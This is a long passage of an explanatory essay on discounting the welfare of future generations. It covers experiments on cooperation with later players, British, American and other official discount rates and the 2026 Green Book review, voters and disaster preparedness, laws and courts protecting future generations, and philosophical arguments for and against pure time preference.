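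The press release quotes the biologist Manfred Milinski, who led the original team, calling the result "a disaster". The result shows that people pay much less when others get the benefit, but it's weak evidence of pure time preference because the tree version changed who benefited as well as when. With a cash bonus, a player went home with €65 if the group shared the cost equally, and a little under €45 on average if the group paid nothing. With trees, the player went home with €20 if the group shared the cost and €40 if it paid nothing. A selfish person with no time preference would therefore pay for the cash bonus but not for the trees. To isolate the effect of time, the researchers would have needed another version, in which the €45 went to living strangers the next day.

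The two cash versions are the only ones that differ just in timing, and both involve the players' own money. The difference between seven successes out of ten and four could easily be due to chance.

The tree-planting groups weren't indifferent either. They paid in an average of €9.50 per player, almost a quarter of their money, and one group reached €116. As in the pool game, much depended on what players expected of each other. Someone certain that the other five would each pay €20 could add €20 and raise the chance of planting €270 worth of trees from 10% to 100%. That is worthwhile for anyone who values a euro spent on trees at more than about eight cents. Someone who expected the others to fall short would expect their own €20 to fund little more than some advertising.

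Players treat free-riders differently when their own money is at stake. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti studied 540 students in groups whose members would probably lose their remaining savings if the group missed its target. Players who paid their share usually covered for those who didn't, and groups failed when there were too many free-riders to cover for. These players had a financial reason to cover for others, because it protected their own savings, but people who will never see the benefit don't have that reason.

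An older experiment comes closer to separating time from social distance. Hurlstone and colleagues describe how Wade-Benzoni (2008) gave $7 to staff at an American university and asked how much they would leave to a later participant, who would receive 1.5 times that amount. The later participant took part either the same day or six months afterwards, and was either a colleague or a student from another university. People left less when the recipient was more distant, either in time or socially. This supports the twelve-country student survey, in which both kinds of distance mattered, and counts against Greene's view that social distance explains everything. But the effect of time may partly reflect uncertainty, because a six-month delay gives people more reason to doubt that the money will arrive.

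### Appeals to legacy

The messages in the Australian experiment came before rounds 1, 4 and 7. One reminded players that they would die but that their actions would outlast them. Another pointed out that future people cannot affect us, and a third recalled the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War and asked players to do the same for those who come next. Groups contributed $32 to $39 in the rounds after each message, compared with about $26 over a similar stretch of rounds in tree-planting groups that read no messages. No message clearly worked better than the others, and the effect of a message read before round 1 could have lasted into round 7.

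Seven of the ten groups that read the messages reached the target, although sharing the cost halved what each player took home. So Milinski's colleagues were probably too pessimistic when they concluded from the first experiment that people need a short-term material reward.

It is less clear that a wish to leave a legacy made the difference. The messages also said that climate change would be disastrous for players' grandchildren and that ignoring later generations was unethical. The instructions told players they would be questioned on what they had read, so they could easily tell which choice the researchers approved of. After the game, players who had read the messages felt no closer to future generations than those in the ordinary tree-planting groups (5.2 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). By chance, the tree-planting groups without messages also contained more people who doubted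 that humans cause climate change. The effect of the messages remained after Hurlstone and colleagues adjusted for this, but with ten groups per version its size is very uncertain. A fairer comparison would give the other groups an equally earnest text about climate change that didn't mention legacy.

### Giving future people a spokesperson

Future Design, a Japanese research programme associated with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, tries to change the discussion within a group. In a 2017 laboratory experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, students in groups of three made a decision that affected later groups, and one of the three was assigned to speak for those later groups. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) reports that groups with such an "imaginary future person" chose the sustainable option more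 often. Researchers have since run the same kind of game with the general public in Bangladeshi cities and villages.

A spokesperson has less power than a binding vote, since one member of three can't outvote the other two. The method can work only by persuading the others or making them uncomfortable about ignoring the next group. That makes it promising for real committees, where nobody can force a majority to hold back. But the spokesperson is following an instruction, so their own choices are weak evidence of what they would want without it. The other members' choices are more informative. Having a spokesperson may make some of them think harder about the future, while others may feel free to argue for their own interests because the future already has an advocate.

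### What the games can and can't measure

The games improve on surveys because holding back costs the players money. They also remove several doubts that made the Maryland answers hard to interpret. The next group are strangers who are no richer than the players, no new technology will refill the pool, and the rules state exactly what will happen if the group takes too much. The 80% chance of another generation resembles a stated risk of extinction, and players can allow for it without having any time preference. When Hauser and colleagues lowered that chance by ten percentage points, the share of pools that survived under voting fell by only about five points.

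The pool games leave out time, because the "future" players are living people who take part soon afterwards. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* uses a similar game, in which the next generation is four people who come to the laboratory about a week later. Somebody with a pure time preference of 5% a year would discount a stranger's payment by only 0.1% over a week. In the French experiment, the five generations were only positions in a sequence, assigned by a computer after everyone had chosen. The games therefore measure generosity towards strangers who can't repay it, and would give much the same results whether people's pure time preference was zero or 5%. Trees do benefit people who aren't yet born, but the experiments that use them change too many things at once.

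The stakes are also small. Players in the American pool game could earn at most $1 on top of their fee, and those in the French one earned €2.58 on average. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) gave each player €10, and the next group could play only if a group of three left €15, or €5 each. Balmford and colleagues count that study among those in which groups often fail without a vote. So higher stakes don't seem to change this, though €5 is far less than the cost of giving up a car or a job in a coal mine.

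Real generations also overlap. Parents may live for decades with the effects of their choices, which should make them more careful. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves, and cooperation rose. The effect disappeared when the researchers played recordings of people chatting, perhaps because the noise made players feel part of a crowd and so less likely to benefit.

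### Preferences and rules

A group can neglect its successors because its members care little about them, or because the rules stop people who do care from acting on it. The outcome can look the same in both cases. In the first American experiment, two thirds of the players gave up money for the next group, but pools were still emptied. High emissions and overfished seas are therefore poor evidence of how much individuals care about the people who will live with the results.

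Researchers can test which explanation applies by changing the rules while keeping the people the same. The neglect almost disappeared when Hauser and colleagues introduced a binding vote and when Bayle and colleagues let one person decide, so the rules caused most of the neglect in those games. The tree-planting results point more towards preferences, because cooperation fell when the benefit went to somebody else, even though the rules were the same as in the cash version.

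The remedy depends on whether the rules or people's preferences are at fault. If the rules are at fault, people need a way to commit themselves together, and they may welcome limits that they wouldn't observe alone. Better rules for combining preferences won't help if the preferences themselves are the problem. When three of the five players in a group want 20 units, a median vote empties the pool every time, and the players who come next have no vote.

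## Official discount rates, elections and laws for future generations

People born in the next century can't vote on today's policies, so their interests depend on officials, politicians and judges whom the living choose. Officials come closest to quantifying those interests. When a government considers a sea wall or a railway, its economists use a social discount rate to convert future costs and benefits into present values, and some governments publish how they set the rate.

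### The British rate

British officials appraise policies using the Green Book, the Treasury's manual. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement issued in February, builds the standard rate from the Ramsey rule plus an allowance for catastrophic risk, $L$:

$$r = \delta + L + \eta g = 0.5\% + 1.0\% + (1.0 \times 2.0\%) = 3.5\%$$

Pure time preference makes up a seventh of the discount rate. Its value, 0.5%, is the midpoint of the 0% to 1% range that the Treasury's advisers called plausible in 2018.

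The 1% for catastrophe is twice as large and harder to interpret. The Treasury says it covers disruptions such as natural disasters unconnected with the project, plus a small premium because most projects pay off best when the economy is doing well. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, point out that the figure combines existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that projects become obsolete, in unspecified amounts. If the whole 1% were a yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Unlike after extinction, others can still benefit from a project after one person dies, so any part of $L$ that reflects individual mortality discounts later people much as pure time preference does.

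The Treasury leaves the growth allowance out of the discount rate it uses for effects on health and life. That rate is 1.5%, a third of which is pure time preference.

The standard rate falls from 3.5% for the first 30 years to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. The health rate falls in proportion, to 1.29% and then 1.07%. At the health rate, a life saved in 100 years counts for 0.28 of a life saved now. With pure time preference alone, it would count for 0.65.

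The Treasury justifies the decline by uncertainty about the inputs, though it resembles hyperbolic discounting. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. After 100 years, the discount factors are 0.37 and 0.008, and their average of 0.19 corresponds to a constant rate of 1.7%. The same calculation for ten years gives 2.8%.

For projects lasting more than 50 years, the Treasury also asks appraisers to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. It cites Stern's 2006 review, which rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds where a policy irreversibly transfers substantial wealth from the future to the present. Without it, the discount rate starts at 3.0% and falls in steps to 0.86% after 300 years. At these rates, a £1 billion harm a century from now has a present value of £77 million, compared with £51 million on the standard schedule. The Treasury treats the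 difference, £26 million here, as an estimate of the transfer that pure time preference causes.

### The 2026 revision

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) concluded that a new review of the discount rate would help officials fairly assess large projects with long-term benefits. The Treasury then commissioned Freeman and Groom, who reported in June 2026.

They recommended keeping pure time preference at 0.5%. Some theories of welfare imply zero, they noted, and there are few good estimates of what the public wants, so they relied on the best available evidence and on expert opinion. They changed nearly everything else. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised $\eta$ to 1.25 and subtracted half a point for rare economic disasters, because the possibility of a much poorer future is a reason to save more now. This gives

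$$0.5\% + (1.25 \times 1.5\%) - 0.5\% = 1.875\%$$

Freeman and Groom rounded this to 2% after comparing it with yields on inflation-protected government bonds, a survey of people who use or study the rate, and other countries' guidelines. They then added 1% for the risk of a typical public project, for a total of 3%. Their proposed rate falls to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75. Beyond 125 years, where small changes in the assumptions make an enormous difference, they propose that officials analyse the effects on welfare directly instead of applying a standard rate.

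On this schedule, a benefit in year 100 has a weight of 0.078, almost the same as in the Treasury's test without pure time preference (0.077). Lower growth forecasts and a new treatment of risk would therefore increase the weight of benefits to people a century away about as much as abolishing pure time preference would have under the old schedule.

Freeman and Groom also recommended dropping that test. They argue that the Treasury should have a single view of social welfare, and that officials should instead report a long project's undiscounted benefits year by year so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Ministers would then see more clearly who gains and when, but no longer how much difference pure time preference makes.

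Officials would also drop the separate discount rate for health. They would instead convert health benefits into money, assume that the value of health rises over time, and apply the ordinary rate. If that value rises by 2% a year, discounting it at 3% is roughly equivalent to discounting health itself at 1%. If it rises by only 1.5%, in line with the new growth forecast, the effective rate on health is still about 1.5%. The assumed growth in the value of health could therefore matter as much to future patients as the entire allowance for pure time preference.

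Projects that protect society against disasters would get a much lower rate, 1.5% at first and 0.75% after 75 years, because they bring most of their benefits when people are worst off and extra resources do the most good. Freeman and Groom give pandemic preparedness as an example. A benefit from such a project in year 100 would have a weight of 0.34, more than four times that of an ordinary benefit that year.

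The government cut the headline rate to 3% in its 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), Freeman's employer, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The cut raises the weight of a benefit 30 years away by 16%, from 0.36 to 0.41.

### American rates and the cost of carbon

American regulators take their discount rates from financial markets. In 2003, the White House budget office's Circular A-4 told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 7% was an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 3% was roughly the after-inflation yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous three decades. Agencies could also test a lower but still positive rate when a rule affected later generations.

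Neither figure has a separate component for pure time preference. Bond yields reflect savers' choices about when to spend their own money, along with growth, risk and monetary policy, so the circular did not need to include a judgment about how much a future person's welfare matters.

Bond yields had fallen by 2023. That November, the Biden administration updated the circular, replacing the 3% and 7% rates with 2% and adding lower rates for very distant effects. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new version and restore the old one.

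These changes strongly affect the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the total harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2021, the Biden administration used an interim figure of $51 at a 3% discount rate. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate was $190 at 2%. Part of the rise came from better models of climate damage. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert and colleagues, 2022) used similar updated models and found that lowering the rate from 3% to 2% alone raised the cost from $80 to $185.

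The first Trump administration estimated the social cost of carbon at about $1 to $7 per ton of carbon dioxide, counting only damage within the United States and discounting at 3% and 7%. In 2025, the second Trump administration withdrew the official estimates and told agencies to leave the social cost of carbon out of their decisions unless a statute plainly required it. Leaving climate damage out gives it no weight at any discount rate, even when it would harm children alive today.

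### Rates in other countries

The Norwegian finance ministry uses a discount rate of 4% for the first 40 years, 3% until year 75 and 2% after that. The initial 4% combines a risk-free return of 2.5% with a risk premium of 1.5%. In 2020, a Dutch government working group recommended 2.25%, made up of a risk-free return of −1% and a risk premium of 3.25%. The risk-free return was negative because safe bonds were yielding less than inflation, so it is weak evidence of how much the Dutch state values future people.

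The German Environment Agency's 2020 guidance, by contrast, shows the effect of pure time preference clearly. It puts the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year at €195 with a pure time preference of 1% and €680 with none. The other assumptions are the same, so one percentage point of pure time preference reduces the estimated harm by 71%.

To compare these rates, suppose that a policy will cause a harm worth 1 million in 100 years, after inflation and in any currency. On the British schedule in force at the start of 2026, its present value is

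$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1.035^{30} \times 1.03^{45} \times 1.025^{25}} \approx 50{,}800$$

The table gives the same calculation for the other rates.

| Official rate | Present value of the harm | Pure time preference in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 7% (2003) | 1,150 | Not stated |
| Norway, 4% falling to 2% | 45,100 | Not stated |
| United Kingdom, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | 50,800 | 0.5 points at first |
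| United States, 3% (2003) | 52,000 | Not stated |
| United Kingdom, test without pure time preference | 77,400 | None |
| United Kingdom, 2026 review's proposal | 77,800 | 0.5 points |
| Netherlands, 2.25% (2020) | 108,000 | Not stated |
| United States, constant 2% (2023) | 138,000 | 0.2 points in the Environmental Protection Agency's calibration |

The highest figure is 120 times the lowest, and both come from the United States. The lowest is based on the assumptions that public money could have earned 7% a year elsewhere for a century and that somebody would have kept reinvesting the returns for the people who suffer the harm.

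### Stern, Nordhaus and climate advice

A small pure time preference hardly affects the case for a railway but can decide the case for cutting emissions. A rate of 0.5% a year reduces the value of a benefit 30 years away by 14% and one 200 years away by 63%. Much of the harm from carbon dioxide arrives over centuries, which is why economists argued fiercely about Stern's near-zero rate.

Stern called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured a low carbon tax that would rise over time. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus ran his own climate model with different inputs to test how much of their disagreement came from discounting. His standard version used a pure time preference of 1.5%, higher than the 1% in the earlier comparison.

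| Inputs | Best carbon tax in 2015, per tonne of carbon |
|---|---|
| Nordhaus: $\delta = 1.5\%$, $\eta = 2$ | $35 |
| Stern: $\delta = 0.1\%$, $\eta = 1$ | $360 |
| Stern's $\delta$ with a higher $\eta$: $\delta = 0.1\%$, $\eta = 3$ | $36 |

With Stern's inputs, Nordhaus's model gave a tax about ten times as high, although the climate science in it hadn't changed. The last row shows that a low pure time preference doesn't guarantee a higher tax, because a high $\eta$ can cancel its effect.

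But that combination has awkward implications. At $\eta = 3$, an extra dollar does eight times as much good for somebody with half the income. A government that believed this would transfer far more money from rich to poor than any does now. It would also give great weight to futures in which growth fails and later people are poorer than we are. Anyone who uses a high $\eta$ to justify a low carbon tax should be ready to apply it to these questions too.

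Nordhaus chose the third set of inputs to match the returns people actually earn on their savings. He thought a discount rate far below those returns would lead a government to pass up better investments. Stern thought the behaviour of living savers couldn't settle what they owe to people who have no part in the market. The German figures, which hold $\eta$ and growth fixed, are better evidence of how pure time preference alone affects climate advice. A policy that costs €400 for each tonne it saves looks worthwhile when pure time preference is set at zero, but wasteful when it is set at 1%.

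### Voters and disaster preparedness

An appraisal can recommend protecting later people, but politicians also need to win the next election. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential election results by county from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but gained none from spending on preparedness, such as strengthening buildings or moving homes away from rivers.

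Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. If that is right, voters reward the wrong kind of spending, and governments respond by underinvesting in prevention.

The estimated return is so high that ordinary pure time preference can't explain the voters' behaviour. Even if the whole $15 arrived 20 years later, a voter would have to discount at more than 14.5% a year to prefer keeping the dollar. Many of the people protected would be voters themselves.

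A simpler explanation is that voters rarely notice prevention. Flood victims who receive a cheque know that the government helped them, but people whose houses stayed dry may not know that a flood was ever likely. The federal government also spent far less on preparedness than on relief, which makes any electoral reward for preparedness harder to detect. *Preventing Prevention* (2019), by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty, uses a formal model to show that even fully rational voters may withhold support for prevention when they can't tell whether it is necessary or just a way to hand out contracts.

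Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested the motives more directly with a US survey experiment that varied when a policy's benefits would arrive. People supported the policy less when its benefits came later, largely because they doubted that it would work so far ahead or that later politicians would keep the promise. There was little sign that impatience itself mattered. This doesn't contradict the voting results, but it casts doubt on the word "myopic" in Healy and Malhotra's title. The voters they studied may have cared about future damage without trusting, or even noticing, what the government was doing to prevent it.

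If so, better information should help, and so should more credible promises, such as a fund that later governments can't easily raid. The neglect still harms people in the future even if nobody intends it, because a voter who demands visible results before the next election gives politicians the same incentive as one who doesn't care about the future.

### Welsh bodies and the future generations commissioner

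Several governments have tried to correct for these incentives by law. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh ministers, councils, health boards and other public bodies to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review how a public body makes decisions and recommend changes. The commissioner can't block a decision, but the body must normally follow the recommendations or publish its reasons for not doing so.

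Courts have added little to these powers. When campaigners challenged a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, a High Court judge refused to let them rely on the Act, calling its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational".

Supporters' best-known example of the Act's influence is the rejection of a planned motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road, and in 2019 First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it against the advice of the inspector who had led the public inquiry. Drakeford said he gave more weight than the inspector to the environmental damage, which fits the purpose of the Act. But he also said the Welsh government couldn't afford the road, so he might have rejected it without the Act. The Act probably helped opponents by giving them an official advocate and legal language for their objections, but we can't tell from this case whether it was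 decisive.

### The German climate ruling

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has much more power, because it can strike down legislation. In March 2021, it ruled on complaints against the 2019 climate law, several of them from young people. The law limited emissions until 2030 but did not set out enough detail for later years. The judges used an estimate that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share to limit warming. The emissions allowed up to 2030 would leave less than 1 billion tonnes for all later years.

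The judges reasoned that such a law would force extremely harsh restrictions after 2030, when almost everything people do might still involve emissions. By letting people emit freely now, parliament was already limiting their freedom later. The court therefore held that the constitution requires parliament to spread the burden more fairly over time. This reasoning involves no discount rate, because each tonne emitted in 2025 leaves one tonne less to emit in 2035.

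The court gave parliament until the end of 2022 to fix the law, and parliament did so within two months of the ruling's publication. It raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% below the 1990 level, and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. Of the measures here, this one has the clearest effect on a decision. The European Union had already tightened its target, so Germany would probably have had to go further at some point, but it acted so quickly because of the ruling.

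The court's ruling protects people not yet born less than the headlines suggested. The complainants succeeded because the law threatened their own freedom later in life. The judges said the state also has a duty to protect future generations, but that people who don't yet exist have no individual rights anyone can enforce in court today. Parliament can also still weaken the law, as it did in 2024 when it loosened the rules requiring each sector of the economy to meet its own annual limit.

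### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024, United Nations members adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take the long-term effects of their decisions into account and agreed to review progress in 2028. The declaration isn't a treaty, creates no court or budget, and lets each government decide how to carry it out. No government has clearly changed a major decision because of it. Its most plausible effect would be indirect, through campaigners and judges quoting it in national disputes.

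The European Commission appointed its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, in late 2024. His tasks include drawing up a strategy for it, and in 2025 the Commission asked a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens for recommendations. The strategy will not be binding until the Commission turns it into proposals that governments and the European Parliament accept, and there is no good evidence yet that this work has changed a law or a budget. The Commission's guidelines recommend a 3% discount rate for assessing policies. It could require a second calculation without pure time preference, as the British Treasury has done, and this would not need new legislation.

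Living voters can also remove institutions that protect future generations, and governments have a reason to weaken any such body with enough power to frustrate them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills, and let the post lapse after a single term. Hungary had an independent ombudsman for future generations from 2008, but a few years later it made the post a deputy to a general ombudsman.

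### Official choices compared with citizens' preferences

British officials appear to discount the future less than their citizens do, if the Maryland survey is the comparison. The median person in that survey wanted 44 lives saved in 100 years in exchange for one now, while the British health rates imply 3.6 lives. Official rates on money, mostly between 2% and 4%, are also far below the 10% or more that many people require to wait a year for their own money.

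By contrast, over half of the British adults interviewed by Graham and colleagues preferred a health policy that saved more lives in each later generation, which is inconsistent with any positive discount rate on lives. When Law and colleagues told Americans the chance that a rescue would succeed, those willing to trade present lives for future ones treated between 1.2 and 12 lives a century away as equal to one now, depending on the wording. The official British figure falls inside that range, so on this evidence the Treasury does not clearly discount future lives more or less than people do.

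Officials don't simply copy public preferences when they set discount rates. Britain's pure time preference rate of 0.5% rests largely on expert judgement, and American rates come from bond markets. Britain recently cut its discount rate in large part because growth forecasts fell, not because officials changed how much weight they give future people.

Elections are more likely to amplify discounting. Voters who would welcome protection from a flood give politicians little reason to provide it, because they don't see the benefit before they vote. Similarly, in the games where most players were willing to hold back, the pool ran out anyway. Among the legal remedies, only the German court could overrule elected politicians, and policy clearly changed only in that case. The Welsh commissioner can embarrass ministers who ignore the future, while the declaration in New York relies on governments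 to keep their promises.

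## Whether discounting future welfare is a moral error

A government can measure how much its citizens discount future welfare, but it can't tell from that measurement whether they are right to do so. The moral dispute is only about pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight just because it comes later, because even someone who gives equal weight to welfare at all times would take account of uncertainty, economic growth and the risk of extinction.

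### The case for temporal neutrality

Most moral philosophers who have written about pure time preference reject it. Their usual argument has two premises:

1. We should give one person's welfare less weight than another's only if there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Living later is not in itself a morally relevant difference.

Welfare should be weighted differently only where there is a morally relevant difference, such as a difference in need or desert. A woman born in 2150 is no less deserving for being born then, and a broken leg will hurt her as much as it hurts anyone today. Equal welfare should therefore count equally whenever it occurs.

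The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date of someone's happiness can't affect its value from an impartial point of view, though he allowed for uncertainty about the future. Ramsey (1928) called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* quotes an earlier, private after-dinner talk in which he was less strict, saying that the end of the world was so far off that its present value at compound interest was almost nothing.

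The two premises don't require anyone to maximise total welfare, so people can accept them without being utilitarians. John Rawls, the best-known modern critic of utilitarianism, rejected pure time preference. Nordhaus nevertheless dismissed Stern's near-zero rate as a product of British utilitarianism.

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit (1981) argued that discounting future welfare is unjustified. He developed the case in a 1992 essay with Tyler Cowen, which examined the usual reasons for discounting individually. One reason is that distant forecasts are often less reliable, but some are very reliable, such as the forecast that nuclear waste will still be radioactive. Cowen and Parfit concluded that we should discount a forecast for being unreliable, regardless of its date.

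Discounting welfare over time can be compared with discounting it over distance. Suppose a government discounted deaths by 1% for every 100 kilometres between the victim and the capital. A death 10,000 kilometres away would have a weight of 0.37, the same as a death a century away discounted at 1% a year. Hardly anyone would defend this policy, although we often know less about distant places and have fewer ties to people there. If those reasons don't justify a discount per kilometre, it is hard to see why they would justify one per year.

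Even if a later death is no less bad than an earlier one, it doesn't follow that everyone must care equally about both. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. His relationship to her gives him a reason to favour her that strangers don't have. Temporal neutrality could therefore be right about the value of welfare even if living people have reason to favour those closer to them in time.

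### Partiality to nearer generations

Most people think parents may favour their children over strangers, and their grandchildren too, though less strongly. The tie weakens with each generation. Mogensen argues that this can justify a positive pure time preference, and calls this practice "discounting for kinship".

One of Parfit's two objections in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) was that special ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that they clearly do. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers onto one, but would think it wrong for a parent to divert it onto their own child.

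Parfit's other objection has more force. Partiality gives some people extra weight on top of the concern we owe everyone, and distance in time can remove only that extra weight, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a living stranger. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, the welfare of one person today outweighs that of 1,710 people in 500 years. Anyone who accepts this must also put one of us ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He suggests that the weight on future people should never fall below 1/500.

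To see how the rate falls, suppose that a parent gives strangers a weight of 1 and their own child a weight of 10, and that the extra 9 halves with each generation. Descendants $n$ generations away then have a weight of

$$1 + 9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table gives the yearly discount rate between each generation and the one before it, if generations last 30 years.

| Descendants | Weight | Yearly discount rate |
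|---|---|---|
| Children | 10 | |
| Grandchildren | 5.5 | 2.0% |
| Great-grandchildren | 3.25 | 1.8% |
| Fifth generation | 1.56 | 1.0% |
| Tenth generation | 1.02 | 0.06% |

Within the family, weighting welfare by kinship looks like an ordinary pure time preference for about a century, after which the preference almost disappears. The descendants of strangers have a weight of 1 throughout. Kinship therefore supports giving one's family much more weight than everyone else, with a decline over the first few generations, but it doesn't support discounting at a steady yearly rate.

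Discounting is hard to justify by kinship in climate policy, because much of the harm from climate change will fall on poor countries. A rich country can cut its emissions to help people who will live in poor countries later, or spend the same money on people who live in those countries now. Both groups are strangers to most of the rich country's citizens, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the people alive now.

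Mogensen replies that the climate is a matter for everyone alive to address together. He imagines three people drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger. The two mothers can save two of the three, but only by working together. Neither has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they clearly have most reason to save their two children. Similarly, everyone in the next generation will be the child of somebody now alive, so living people together may have reason to put that generation first.

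The example is persuasive about children and grandchildren, but humanity rarely makes decisions as a whole. A finance ministry acts for one country, and a donor acts alone. Mogensen leaves open whether humanity can have reasons as a group and whether these would bind its members. He also accepts that treating humanity as one family doesn't remove the limit on discounting. Human strangers might have existed on another planet, and the fact that they don't doesn't justify caring less about our descendants.

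Partiality is also largely optional. A parent may buy an expensive present rather than buy a cheap one and donate to charity, but doesn't have to. Mogensen thinks morality requires some partiality towards closer relatives, though far less than it allows. A generation that gives its descendants' welfare as much weight as its own does nothing wrong.

### A stronger duty to people nearer in time

Lloyd (2021) argues in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, and that we must sometimes save the smaller of two groups because it is nearer in time.

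In Lloyd's main example, somebody trapped in a military bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many people he has asked would disarm the first. Anybody with a pure time preference above 0.26% a year should agree. But a temporally neutral person should also agree if they think there is more than a one-in-six chance that the second missile's target town will empty, or that somebody else will stop the missile, before it hits.

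Frederick's 2003 survey seems to conflict with this view, because 64% of respondents to one version said that a death from pollution next year and one in a century were equally bad. Lloyd replies that how bad a death is and how strongly we must prevent it are separate questions. In another version, the median respondent considered saving 324 lives 100 years from now equivalent to saving 100 this year. Frederick suspected that merely offering such a choice suggests to people that later lives should count for less.

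Lloyd also rejects Ramsey's view that discounting comes from weak imagination. People may picture their own old age poorly, but it is less obvious that they picture 5,000 strangers today more vividly than 6,000 similar strangers later. He cites two studies in which people who were impatient about their own money were no keener than others on policies with early benefits. But in Coleman and DeSteno's experiments, changing only the date reduced sympathy for a stranger, so weak imagination may explain part of the preference for earlier benefits.

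Lloyd explains why nearness should matter by comparing it to friendship. At any moment, a person can affect only later events, and no faster than light. He calls everything a person could affect their region of moral concern. The person in the bunker and the people in the first town share responsibility for the next seventy years, while the people threatened by the second missile will live too late to change those years. In his view, sharing this responsibility creates a special obligation.

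This lets him answer the comparison with space. Light can travel halfway round the Earth in about a fifteenth of a second, so everyone alive can affect nearly the same future. On his account, the duty to save lives doesn't weaken with distance in space.

A shared region probably does not create much of an obligation. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, a 2024 paper in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, Beard and Kaczmarek also defend discounting but reject this explanation. They point out that living people might have owned slaves and would then have shared a duty to pay reparations. It would be absurd if that possibility gave them stronger duties to one another. Actual shared burdens do not explain stronger duties either. A divorced father shares the care of his children with his ex-wife, but if she and his daughter are both trapped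 in a fire, he should save his daughter.

Lloyd accepts that his explanation covers only beings who can have duties. Cows have no duties, so it gives no reason to save a cow today rather than one in 2200. Most people who favour the present probably don't limit that preference to beings who can have duties.

Even Lloyd rejects discounting at a steady rate, which would eventually make one life today outweigh a billion later ones. He thinks the weight given to later lives should level off above zero, because we owe something to every stranger. That minimum weight can determine where a donor should give. The Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, saves a life for about $3,500. On the most optimistic estimate Lloyd cites, spending the same money to prevent human extinction caused by biotechnology would add 500 expected lives, nearly all in the distant future. The bed nets then do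 better if the minimum weight is somewhat below 1/500 of that of a life today, which Lloyd finds plausible, and worse if it is above 1/500. On the most pessimistic estimate, $3,500 adds only half an expected life, so the bed nets do better even without discounting.

A discount that levels off can also make a society reverse its plans, as hyperbolic discounting does. Mogensen sees no irrationality in this, because the people who reverse the plan won't be the people who made it. Lloyd imagines a man whose foundation supports his archaeologist wife's museum. If she dies and he marries a cancer researcher, he will owe more support to cancer research. His duties change without any mistake on his part, but he has a reason now to restrict his later choices. A generation with such a discount has the same reason to restrict the choices of the next.

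Sung offers another defence of discounting, extending the philosopher Caspar Hare's argument that caring about people means sharing their preferences, so if a friend wants relief from pain soon, we should want it soon for her. But this reasoning applies only to timing within one life. A woman born in 2150 has no wish to have lived earlier, so sharing her preferences gives us no reason to discount her whole life.

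### Who else can help

Beard and Kaczmarek start from the fact that we can affect the future but not the past. Only people alive now can help people now, while people in 2150 can get help from us and from one another. In their example, an accident traps miners in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through only from A to B. You are in A and can help one person. Beard and Kaczmarek think you should help someone in A, because rescuers in B can't reach A. If everyone showed equal concern for both groups, the miners in B would receive more care in total.

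Part of this can be explained without pure time preference. If other rescuers will probably save the miner in B, your help does less good there. But if you know that nobody else in B will act, the miner there needs you as much as the miner in A does. It seems irrelevant that other people could have helped, just as a drowning child's need is no less urgent because a crowd is standing by. Beard and Kaczmarek acknowledge a similar difficulty and leave it for later work.

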